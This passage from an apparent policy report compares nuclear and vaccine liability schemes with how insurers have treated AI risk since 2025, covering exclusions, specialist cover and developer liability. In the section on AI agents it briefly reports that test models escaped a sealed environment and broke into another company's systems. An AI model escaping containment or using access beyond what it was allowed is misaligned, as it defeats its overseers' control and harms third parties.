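| Government's part | Next $500 million | No fixed sum for large reactors; Congress decides whether to add money |
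| Cap on the industry's liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident now did $10 billion of damage to the public, the insurers' pool would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If the damage were $30 billion, the charge for each reactor would be the full $158 million plus a 5 percent surcharge, and the combined funds would cover a little over half of the damage. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify how much Congress must pay.

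Even the money within the cap could arrive slowly. In 2020 an operator could owe up to about $138 million per reactor, but no more than $20.5 million of it in any one year, so paying in full could have taken almost seven years.

The Act also makes it easier to claim. The operator's insurance covers anyone who may be liable, including the company that designed the reactor or supplied a valve, so victims need not work out whom to sue. Since 1966, people harmed by a severe accident have had to prove only that they were injured, that radiation caused the injury and how much they lost, which amounts to strict liability. Someone who falls ill decades later still has three years to claim after learning of the illness and its cause. For British asbestos workers in the 1930s, the deadline could pass before they fell ill.

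All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. This exclusion leaves fewer people unprotected than a nanotechnology exclusion might, because the Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear plant operators to buy separate insurance for such accidents.

### What the insurers' pool inspects

The pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers, and it is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the country. Seth Breitmaier, one of its engineers, explained on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the broker WTW, that they visit plants to make a claim less likely and to make sure that the pool can defend itself if one arrives. They check how the plant monitors its groundwater and radioactive releases, prevents fires, handles and ships waste, and prepares for emergencies. For workers, they check training, contamination control and the measurement of each person's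 radiation dose.

These aims usually lead to the same precautions. A good record of a worker's radiation dose can reveal a dangerous job and can also defeat a lawsuit twenty years later by showing that the dose was tiny. The 1980 paper *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* says that the inspections were meant to protect the pool's assets, because claims over routine exposure were becoming a more realistic threat. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the visits as a supplement to those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-inspection body.

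Poor results can raise a plant's premium, but only modestly. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even a 20 percent surcharge would add only about $220,000 a year. A threat to withhold coverage should influence an operator more, because it must show the NRC that it can pay claims, and every operator has always used insurance to do so.

The pool also sets aside about three-quarters of each premium for claims and returns part of what is left after ten years. The refund depends on claims across the industry, so each operator has a small stake in how the others behave. In 2018 the pool returned 92 percent of the money it had set aside in 2008.

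From 1957 to 2018 it paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents. Inspections may have helped keep that figure low, but the NRC and the industry's institute also oversaw the same plants, and nobody has separated their effects. Sixty years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because experts expected catastrophes to be extremely rare.

### Three Mile Island

The pool's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and they returned several thousand dollars. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a suit over economic losses near the plant.

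The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The accident cost the pool about $71 million, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. That was about half the $140 million of private cover then available, so neither the pooled payment nor the government's share was needed. Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable effects on anyone's health. Afterwards the pool raised its limit to $160 million and raised its prices only slightly. It also kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many other businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price.

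Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost fourteen times what the pool paid. The cap does not protect an operator from cleanup costs like these.

### Whether the cap weakens care

People who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court and won in 1977. The judge held that the cap let an accident destroy property without compensation and put the cost on a few citizens, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). He also found that it tended to "encourage irresponsibility" among the people who build and own reactors.

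The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the cap did not loosen the government's licensing rules, and that the utility itself would perhaps suffer the largest losses in an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island about nine months later supported the second point.

Economists would add that bankruptcy already limits liability. A utility worth $2 billion cannot pay $10 billion in damages, so unlimited liability deters it no more than liability of $2 billion. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) concludes that a cap set well above what a company could pay, together with compulsory insurance, is better than leaving the company unable to pay the damages it owes. Trout recommends a similar scheme for AI.

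That argument is stronger on compensating victims than on giving operators a reason to prevent accidents. Under the present rules, an operator that causes a $10 billion accident owes the same $100 million per reactor as operators that did nothing wrong. It pays far less towards the public's losses than it would if it had to pay until its money ran out. But the other operators have a strong reason to watch it, and their institute has put pressure on utilities. Trout cites a case in which the institute helped to remove a utility's senior executives by sharing its warnings, which had been ignored, with the board and the NRC.

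Critics also call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the losses above it. Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has met its aims at a negligible cost to the public. The government has paid almost nothing so far, but a free guarantee has value even if nobody uses it. In the operators' own risk studies, the worst accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost more than $200 billion, so the high estimates are not absurd. If a $57 billion accident has a one-in-a-million chance each year, not having to insure the $41 billion above the cap is worth about $41,000 a year to the operator. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is worth $4.1 million a year, or nearly four times the average premium at a site with one reactor. The cap is a subsidy, but nobody knows the probability of such an accident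 well enough to say whether the subsidy is large.

### The whooping cough vaccine

Before vaccination became common in the 1940s, whooping cough killed thousands of American children each year. In 1976 doctors reported only about 1,000 cases nationwide. Children received the vaccine in a combined injection, DTP, which also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. The injection contained whole killed bacteria and often caused fever. An American study published in 1981 found that about one dose in 1,750 was followed by a convulsion.

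In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed serious neurological illness after vaccination against whooping cough. Vaccination in Britain fell from about 80 percent of children to about 30 percent, and a whooping cough epidemic in the late 1970s brought roughly 100,000 reported cases. A national British study then estimated that one dose in 310,000 caused lasting brain damage, though with a very wide margin of error. American parents heard about the danger mainly from *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a television documentary that a Washington station broadcast in April 1982.

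Parents filed nine suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Their lawyers argued that the companies had given poor warnings or should have developed a purer vaccine like the one Japan had begun using in 1981.

Two of the three American companies selling the vaccine, Wyeth and Connaught, left the market in 1984. The third, Lederle, then had production problems. That December the Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to postpone booster doses for older children so there would be enough for babies. The list price rose from less than 50 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and Lederle attributed $8 of that to liability.

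Lederle told Congress that plaintiffs were seeking damages equal to 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to win, but Lederle could not predict what juries would award, and a single large award could use up the revenue from several hundred thousand doses.

The physical risk alone would have been fairly easy to insure. If the British estimate had been right, a charge of $3.23 a dose would have covered a payment of $1 million to every child with brain damage. But companies could also face claims for illnesses the vaccine had not caused. Suppose one baby in a thousand develops a severe seizure disorder during the first year of life, whether vaccinated or not. Babies received three doses in that year, so about 3 in 52 of these illnesses would begin in the week after an injection by chance. With 3.6 million births a year, that comes to about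 200 children. Each family could cite the recent injection and a television programme that linked the vaccine to such illnesses.

### The 1986 compensation scheme

Congress had protected vaccine makers once before. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, and the government took over the liability so that a national campaign could begin. The epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and taxpayers compensated the victims.

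The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a permanent scheme, which opened in October 1988. A family that believes a vaccine has injured a child must first bring a claim against the government in a special federal court. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the child's illness matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence points to something else. For other illnesses, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. In either case, the family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine was defective.

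The scheme pays for medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable. The money comes from a tax on each dose, originally $4.56 for DTP and now 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents. A family may reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Act makes this hard to win. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court ruled out any claim that a company should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make sure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. The Carolina judge had made a similar objection to the nuclear cap.

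Lawsuits over DTP fell steeply after the scheme opened, and the supply of the vaccine recovered. The Act explains only part of the recovery, because Connaught had returned to the market in 1985, when the price was rising and before Congress passed the Act. The effect on new vaccines may have been larger. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 scheme, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned rose about two and a half times. But the number of manufacturers continued to fall, and the United States ran short of most routine childhood vaccines in the early 2000s. Protection from lawsuits did not change the low prices, mergers and cost of modern factories that also drive companies out.

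### What happened to the alleged brain injuries

The evidence for lasting brain damage weakened as researchers looked harder. In 1988 an English judge heard months of expert testimony in a test case, *Loveday v. Renton*, and decided that the claimant had not shown that the vaccine could cause it. Three years later the Institute of Medicine found some evidence that DTP could cause a brief brain illness, but too little to say whether it caused permanent damage. In 1994 the institute accepted that a few children who had a severe reaction within a week of vaccination might suffer lasting harm. It did not say whether the vaccine had caused the damage or revealed an existing disorder.

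An Australian team led by Samuel Berkovic provided a better explanation in 2006. It tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in SCN1A, a gene that helps control electrical signals in the brain. Most had Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in the first year of life. Fever often sets off the first seizure, so an injection that causes fever can affect when the illness appears. A later study of Dravet patients found that those whose seizures began soon after vaccination fared no worse than the others. Large American studies of vaccinated children also found no increase in serious brain illness.

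The fear of permanent injury was therefore largely mistaken, although the vaccine did cause fevers and convulsions. In 1995 the government removed lasting seizure disorders from the scheme's injury table for DTP and tightened its definition of brain injury. By then the scheme had compensated many families for injuries that the vaccine had probably not caused. This error favored the families and did much less harm than losing the vaccine would have done.

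American doctors switched to a purer whooping cough vaccine in the 1990s. It causes less fever, but its protection fades sooner, which is one reason the disease returned. In 2012 the United States reported more than 48,000 cases, the most since 1955.

### A real risk and a bargaining position

A company that cannot insure against a loss has an honest reason to refuse a project. It also gains if legislators believe it will refuse, because they may then limit its liability. Companies can give the same testimony for either reason, so it helps to look at what they did as well as what they said.

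Multinational Monitor (1986) describes the nuclear industry's position in 1957 as an ultimatum. The gap in insurance was real, but some utilities had obtained construction permits for reactors in 1956, before they had any protection. They may have been confident that Congress would act before the reactors were ready to run. The industry's position was also weakened by private utilities' fear that the government would build power reactors itself, as some members of the Joint Committee wanted. Nobody can know whether the industry would have carried out its threat, because Congress gave it what it wanted. Liability was not the only obstacle. According to EBSCO's history of the period, private electric companies still thought that reactors cost too much to build after the Act passed.

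The vaccine makers gave stronger evidence that they meant what they said, since two of them stopped selling. Connaught's return suggests that a high enough price could have kept at least some companies in the market without a new law, but poorer families and public clinics might not have been able to afford it.

Companies that are protected from liability have little reason to say they could manage without that protection. Reactor owners and suppliers still tell the government that they would probably leave the industry if Congress removed the cap on their liability. They may be right, but no company has had to prove it, because the cap has been in place for almost seventy years. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act, which sets the cap, to 2065.

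The public also had different reasons to accept the two bargains. A country without reactors in 1957 could have burned more coal, which was dangerous too but could supply the electricity. The whooping cough vaccine had no comparable substitute, and in Britain the disease had just returned quickly when parents stopped using it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds public money for such schemes easier to justify where the technology clearly benefits everyone, as vaccination does, and doubts that the same is true of AI.

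The two laws also treat victims differently. The vaccine scheme spreads the cost of many small claims over millions of doses, and it can pay a family even when it is doubtful that the vaccine caused the injury. The nuclear scheme works well for an accident like Three Mile Island, but if the damages from a disaster exceeded the cap, the people living near the reactor would have to share a limited fund and ask Congress for the rest.

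## Artificial intelligence: how insurers have reacted since 2025

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence have insurance policies that do not mention it. If a company's software injured someone, the company's general liability policy would usually pay, because such policies cover accidental injuries whatever technology is involved. Since 2025, many American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from these policies. Other insurers sell separate cover for it, and the world's largest insurance broker has told the industry that excluding AI is a mistake.

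### Silent cover

Insurers call cover silent when a policy neither names a risk nor excludes it. The idea comes from cyber insurance. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya crippled companies such as Maersk and Merck, and some of the losses fell on policies that had not been written with computer attacks in mind. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Lloyd's later required certain property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses. They expect silent AI cover to be harder to sort out, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool used to cause it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. When criminals used a digitally cloned executive to trick staff at the engineering firm Arup out of about $25 million, AI was the tool, but the loss was also an ordinary fraud.

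The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers dislike silent risk because they have not charged for it. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 shops for $2,000 a year each and expects to pay out $1,400 per shop, mostly for customers who slip and fall. If the shops start using chatbots, and these add an average of $200 per shop in claims each year, the insurer's annual margin falls from $3 million to $2 million. It may not notice for some time, because it never asked which shops had a chatbot. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little information about their customers' use of AI.

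Customers have less reason to object. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that an old policy with broad wording and no AI exclusion may cover a new AI risk quite well. Their main worry is that the insurer will dispute a claim, since neither side discussed AI when they signed the policy.

### What the exclusions remove

W.R. Berkley, whose subsidiary excluded nanotechnology in 2008, introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. It wrote the exclusion for three kinds of policy, which cover claims against a company's directors and officers, claims over professional mistakes, and claims against managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development"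 of AI by anyone. Its examples include promises made by a chatbot, failure to notice that somebody else's material was AI-generated, and statements to investors about the company's AI plans.

The word "alleged" means that a claimant might trigger the exclusion merely by asserting that AI was involved. The definition of AI is also very broad, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would seem to include a spam filter. Read literally, the exclusion could leave an accountant without cover if a filter hid a client's email and the accountant missed the client's deadline as a result.

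By November 2025, AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. AIG expected claims from generative AI to increase over time, but said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

Most American insurers take much of their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO published standard exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main versions, which are narrower than Berkley's:

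| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
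| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional mistakes, benefit plans | Any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI |

"Personal and advertising injury" is the insurers' term for harms such as libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. The ISO forms apply only to systems that can create content, such as text, images or computer code. They would probably not apply to a factory robot that used AI only to recognise objects. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own.

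### A chatbot's bad advice

Suppose a swimming-pool supply shop has a chatbot on its website that tells a customer two cleaning products are safe to mix. She mixes them, and the fumes damage her lungs. She wins $400,000 from the shop, which also spends $100,000 on lawyers.

If the shop has an ordinary general liability policy with a $1 million limit, its insurer would probably pay the whole $500,000. The insurer might argue that a chatbot's answer is not an "occurrence", the policy's word for an accident. Insurers are likely to try this, according to an article in National Law Review. The shop would have a good reply, since it neither intended nor expected the injury.

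If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI. CG 40 48 would leave this claim covered, but it would let the insurer refuse to pay if the chatbot had falsely told customers that a rival's products were poisonous and the rival had sued for libel. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for harm from goods already sold or work already finished, which the shop might need if the customer also blamed the cleaning products. Berkley's exclusion does not apply to general liability policies, but it would leave the shop's directors without cover if investors sued them for failing to supervise the chatbot.

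With CG 40 47 in its policy, the shop has to pay the $500,000 itself. It may recover very little from the company that built the AI model. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that its competitors offer similar terms. A shop that had paid $3,000 in that period could recover at most $3,000 under such terms. A small shop may then be unable to pay the woman with damaged lungs, in which case the exclusion has mainly moved the loss to her.

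### Permission to exclude and actual use

The number of approved exclusions has grown quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, as Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

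These records list forms and do not show how many policies contain them. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, and it might then add the form to 100,000 policies or to none. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so its name on a filing is weak evidence of its intentions.

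Regulators have raised few objections. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that states had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found an approval rate of only 41 percent in the first months of 2026, but a rejection rate below 1 percent. The two approval rates are compatible if most of the remaining requests were still pending. When regulators refused a request, they often did so because the wording was too broad or did not properly define generative AI.

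There seems to be no public count of policies containing these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law's article, published later, cites the 2,369 filings but still describes the rollout as limited. About 40 percent of the AI exclusions filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds the main policy's limit. An exclusion in one of those policies would not affect the pool shop's $500,000 claim.

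CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But most insurance policies cover only a few kinds of loss, so a policy for employment disputes would not pay for a fire, whether or not AI had started it. The table is also from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect, and it marks bodily injury from AI defects as covered by general liability policies.

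Insurers that want to exclude AI can therefore attach a standard form that regulators have approved in many states, whereas in 2008 Continental Western had to write its own nanotechnology exclusion and defend it alone. Most insurers may not yet be using the AI form, but they could adopt it quickly because businesses usually renew their policies every year.

### Why insurers want the option

The main reason insurers and brokers give for caution is the risk of correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an AI agent at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. If an error in one model cost each of 10,000 businesses $500,000, the total would be $5 billion. Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers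 at once.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this dependence on a few models was the only truly new problem for insurers. They regard many other AI losses as familiar ones with a new cause. No failure of an AI model has yet produced losses on the scale Kalinich fears. The nearest example is probably the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to ordinary security software disabled computers at many companies at once. Companies use the same AI model for different tasks and check its work to different degrees, so a fault in its medical answers might harm hospitals but not law firms.

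Insurers also lack the data to set a price. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave false information about a discount, while the AI company Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion. An insurer could infer almost nothing about the next case from an average of such cases. Mosaic, which insures some software that uses AI, refuses to cover large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT because it considers their outputs too unpredictable.

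AI agents have made these worries more concrete. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security specialists then advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". A policy that counts only employees and contractors as users may not pay for losses caused by an agent.

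American lawsuits involving generative AI increased by 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. Most of the litigation so far has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, although families have also sued developers over deaths. Insurers that exclude bodily injury are therefore mostly guarding against claims that have not yet arrived in large numbers. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, still described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

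### Cyber insurance as the precedent

Insurers rarely seem to mention asbestos when they explain these exclusions. They usually compare AI with cyber risk. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, gave CSIS's readers a similar account to the one in Risk & Insurance's trade article *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), which includes the line "We did this with cyber." In both, insurers find a new danger hidden in old policies, then exclude it and sell cover for it separately. The law firm Jones Day adds pollution as a precedent in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026). Insurers also filed 554 exclusions in the first months of 2026 for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products, but they treat these as a separate risk from AI.

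Comparing AI to asbestos suggests decades of claims on policies that insurers can no longer change, while comparing it to cyber insurance suggests a temporary gap in cover followed by a profitable new market. The cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and at least some cyber cover was already on sale when ISO began excluding cyber losses from general liability policies. Trades Coverage found no comparable AI policy for building contractors from the insurers that states license to sell standard cover.

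CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to insure than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, which each hit many companies at once, suggest that CSIS overstates the difference. Insurers have sold a great deal of cyber cover even though one event could hit many customers, so correlated losses alone need not prevent a market for AI cover, though they do give insurers a reason to keep their limits low.

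### Marsh's objection

In October 2026 Nick Studer, the head of Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. Studer told investors that AI would become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, similarly says in Tufts Now that after a cyberattack it may be hard to prove whether the attacker used AI to write the malicious software, and so whether an AI exclusion applies.

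Marsh makes its money arranging insurance for businesses, which want broad cover, but separating causes really is difficult. If a builder uses AI to draft one estimate and a wall later collapses, the insurer and the builder could spend years arguing about whether the estimate contributed.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that, without them, an insurer might refuse a customer altogether. This argument is more convincing for a company that sells medical advice from a chatbot than for a bakery that uses AI to write its menus. The chatbot company might get no general liability policy unless it accepted an AI exclusion, and it would still be covered if a visitor tripped in its office. The bakery's use of AI poses little extra risk, so an exclusion would save its insurer hardly any money and might still cause a dispute. Studer's letter accepted that AI agents create some new risks, which brokers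 and insurers would have to work out together.

### Specialist cover and its limits

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer and pays if the system does worse. For example, if a company's software is supposed to make errors in no more than 2 percent of cases, the policy might pay for losses when the rate reaches 5 percent. Munich Re offers up to $50 million under its policy for AI errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has the same limit, and Armilla, which sells cover backed by firms at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million. CFC, the London firm that had excluded illness caused by phone radiation, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

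These sums would comfortably cover the pool shop, but they are small for a large AI developer. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that such cover "doesn't exist on planet Earth." GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry works together on standards, incident data and models of large losses.

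The wording of the new policies matters as much as their limits. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a customer that switches models could lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that simply use ChatGPT. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5 percent of the policy's limit. On a policy with a $10 million limit, that is $250,000, while the largest fines under the Act can exceed €35 million. Leung and colleagues based their survey mainly on what insurers publicly claim to cover, and warn that the contracts may cover less.

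### Testing as a condition of cover

Specialist insurers often run simulations to measure an AI system's error rate before covering it. Customers must therefore let an outsider examine their technology, and a bad result may lead to a higher price or no policy. Beazley, another insurer, asks customers how they manage AI before covering them. In principle, these checks could make AI safer, just as nuclear insurers' inspections encourage better records and training at power plants.

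Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked superficial questions, and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. An AI insurer that insists on expensive tests could likewise lose customers to one that does not.

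Some models are also hard for insurers to test. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that such restrictions prevent insurers from judging what the most advanced models can do. Insurance can also give executives a reason to prefer that nobody write safety problems down. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might deny cover to a company's executives because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally, though that threat could also make executives fix problems sooner.

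### Calls for a government backstop

Some people in the industry want a government backstop for the largest AI losses. Britain set one up for terrorism insurance in 1993, after bombings in London, and the United States did the same in 2002. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, with companies and insurers paying first and the government covering only catastrophic losses above a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed that governments require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as they do with nuclear plant operators.

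AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and trillions more if insurers, customers and investors then withdrew from AI (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). There are no past AI catastrophes to check this estimate against. A loss of $100 billion would equal full payouts on 2,000 policies at the $50 million limit.

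A backstop would be harder to design for AI than for reactors. As CSIS points out, a reactor accident happens at a known site under a single regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Suppose the government agrees to pay losses above $10 billion from any one event, and a flaw in a model leads 5,000 employers to reject job applicants unfairly over eighteen months, at a cost of $3 million per employer. If this counts as one event, losses total $15 billion and the government pays $5 billion. If each employer's case counts as a separate event, the government pays nothing. Congress would have to decide in advance what counts as one event and how much AI developers should contribute compared with the companies that use their models.

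### Effects on companies that use AI

CSIS expects exclusions to slow the adoption of AI, and in the worst case to bring it to a "screeching halt". There is little sign of this so far. In a survey of more than 1,000 leaders in the American building trades, 38 percent said in 2026 that AI was having a measurable effect on their business, up from 17 percent the year before. The survey did not measure the effect of insurance, and most exclusions are too recent to have affected the results much. A company may not learn that its policy has changed until it makes a claim.

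Companies may discover the problem sooner through their contracts. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that many building contracts require standard liability insurance without mentioning AI. A contractor whose insurer adds an AI exclusion could breach such a contract without realising it, or take on a risk that both sides thought was insured. Large builders employ people to watch for such changes, but small ones usually depend on their broker.

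The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90 percent said they needed AI cover. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums. However, companies that use AI heavily may be the keenest to buy, and an extra 10 percent might not cover their claims. If the pool shop in the earlier example paid $2,000 a year, the extra 10 percent would be $200, which would equal the average cost of the chatbot claims and leave nothing for the insurer's expenses.

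A 2026 RAND report, quoted by the Wall Street Journal, describes an "emerging mismatch" between the rapid adoption of AI and the fragmented market for insuring it. If this mismatch continues, many companies will probably keep using AI and bear more of the risk themselves, often without knowing it. No insurer will ask these companies about their safeguards, and those that don't know they are uninsured will have no additional reason to be careful.

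## Artificial intelligence: what liability has and has not changed at developers

The new exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. The companies that build the models face lawsuits of their own. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. SpaceX's earlier prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to an Associated Press report in Mint.

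### What developers tell investors

Many of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are ordinary, such as losing staff or running short of computing power, but its warning about insurance is more unusual. Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also told investors that it might be unable to insure some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all (IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*).

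Anthropic's agents can work inside a customer's systems for days, and they could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic also warns that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such harm. A cap normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a wholesaler pays $3,000 a year for an agent, which wipes a supplier's records while placing an order and causes $2 million of damage. The contract might limit the wholesaler's own claim to $3,000, but the supplier never signed it and could sue for the full $2 million.

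A prospectus is fairly weak evidence of what executives fear. American companies must disclose the main risks when they sell shares, and investors can sue over an important omission, so lawyers have reason to list too many risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly boilerplate and thinks Anthropic played down the danger from its models. But the passage on insurance in Anthropic's filing agrees with what insurers say about correlated losses.

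OpenAI had faced the same problem a year earlier. It had arranged some cover for AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Accounts of the amount differed, but the highest figure was $300 million, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and Anthropic expected to pay part of its settlement from its own funds.

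Neither company resembles Vitek, the bankrupt maker of jaw implants. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to pay 10,000 awards of $10 million each, so the threat of lawsuits on that scale should influence it. But bankruptcy limits a developer's liability just as it limits a utility's. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic could pay only about 13% of it. The incentive to be cautious is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, in the cases that worry people most.

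### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts apply strict liability to products and usually judge services by negligence. The main ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead.

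Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she found that the chatbot was a product. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by lawyers who defend companies, says the question remained open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, says the chatbot was a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This narrower account is probably the most accurate. A complaint that an app has no age check concerns design, for example, while a complaint that it offered a bleak view of life concerns ideas.

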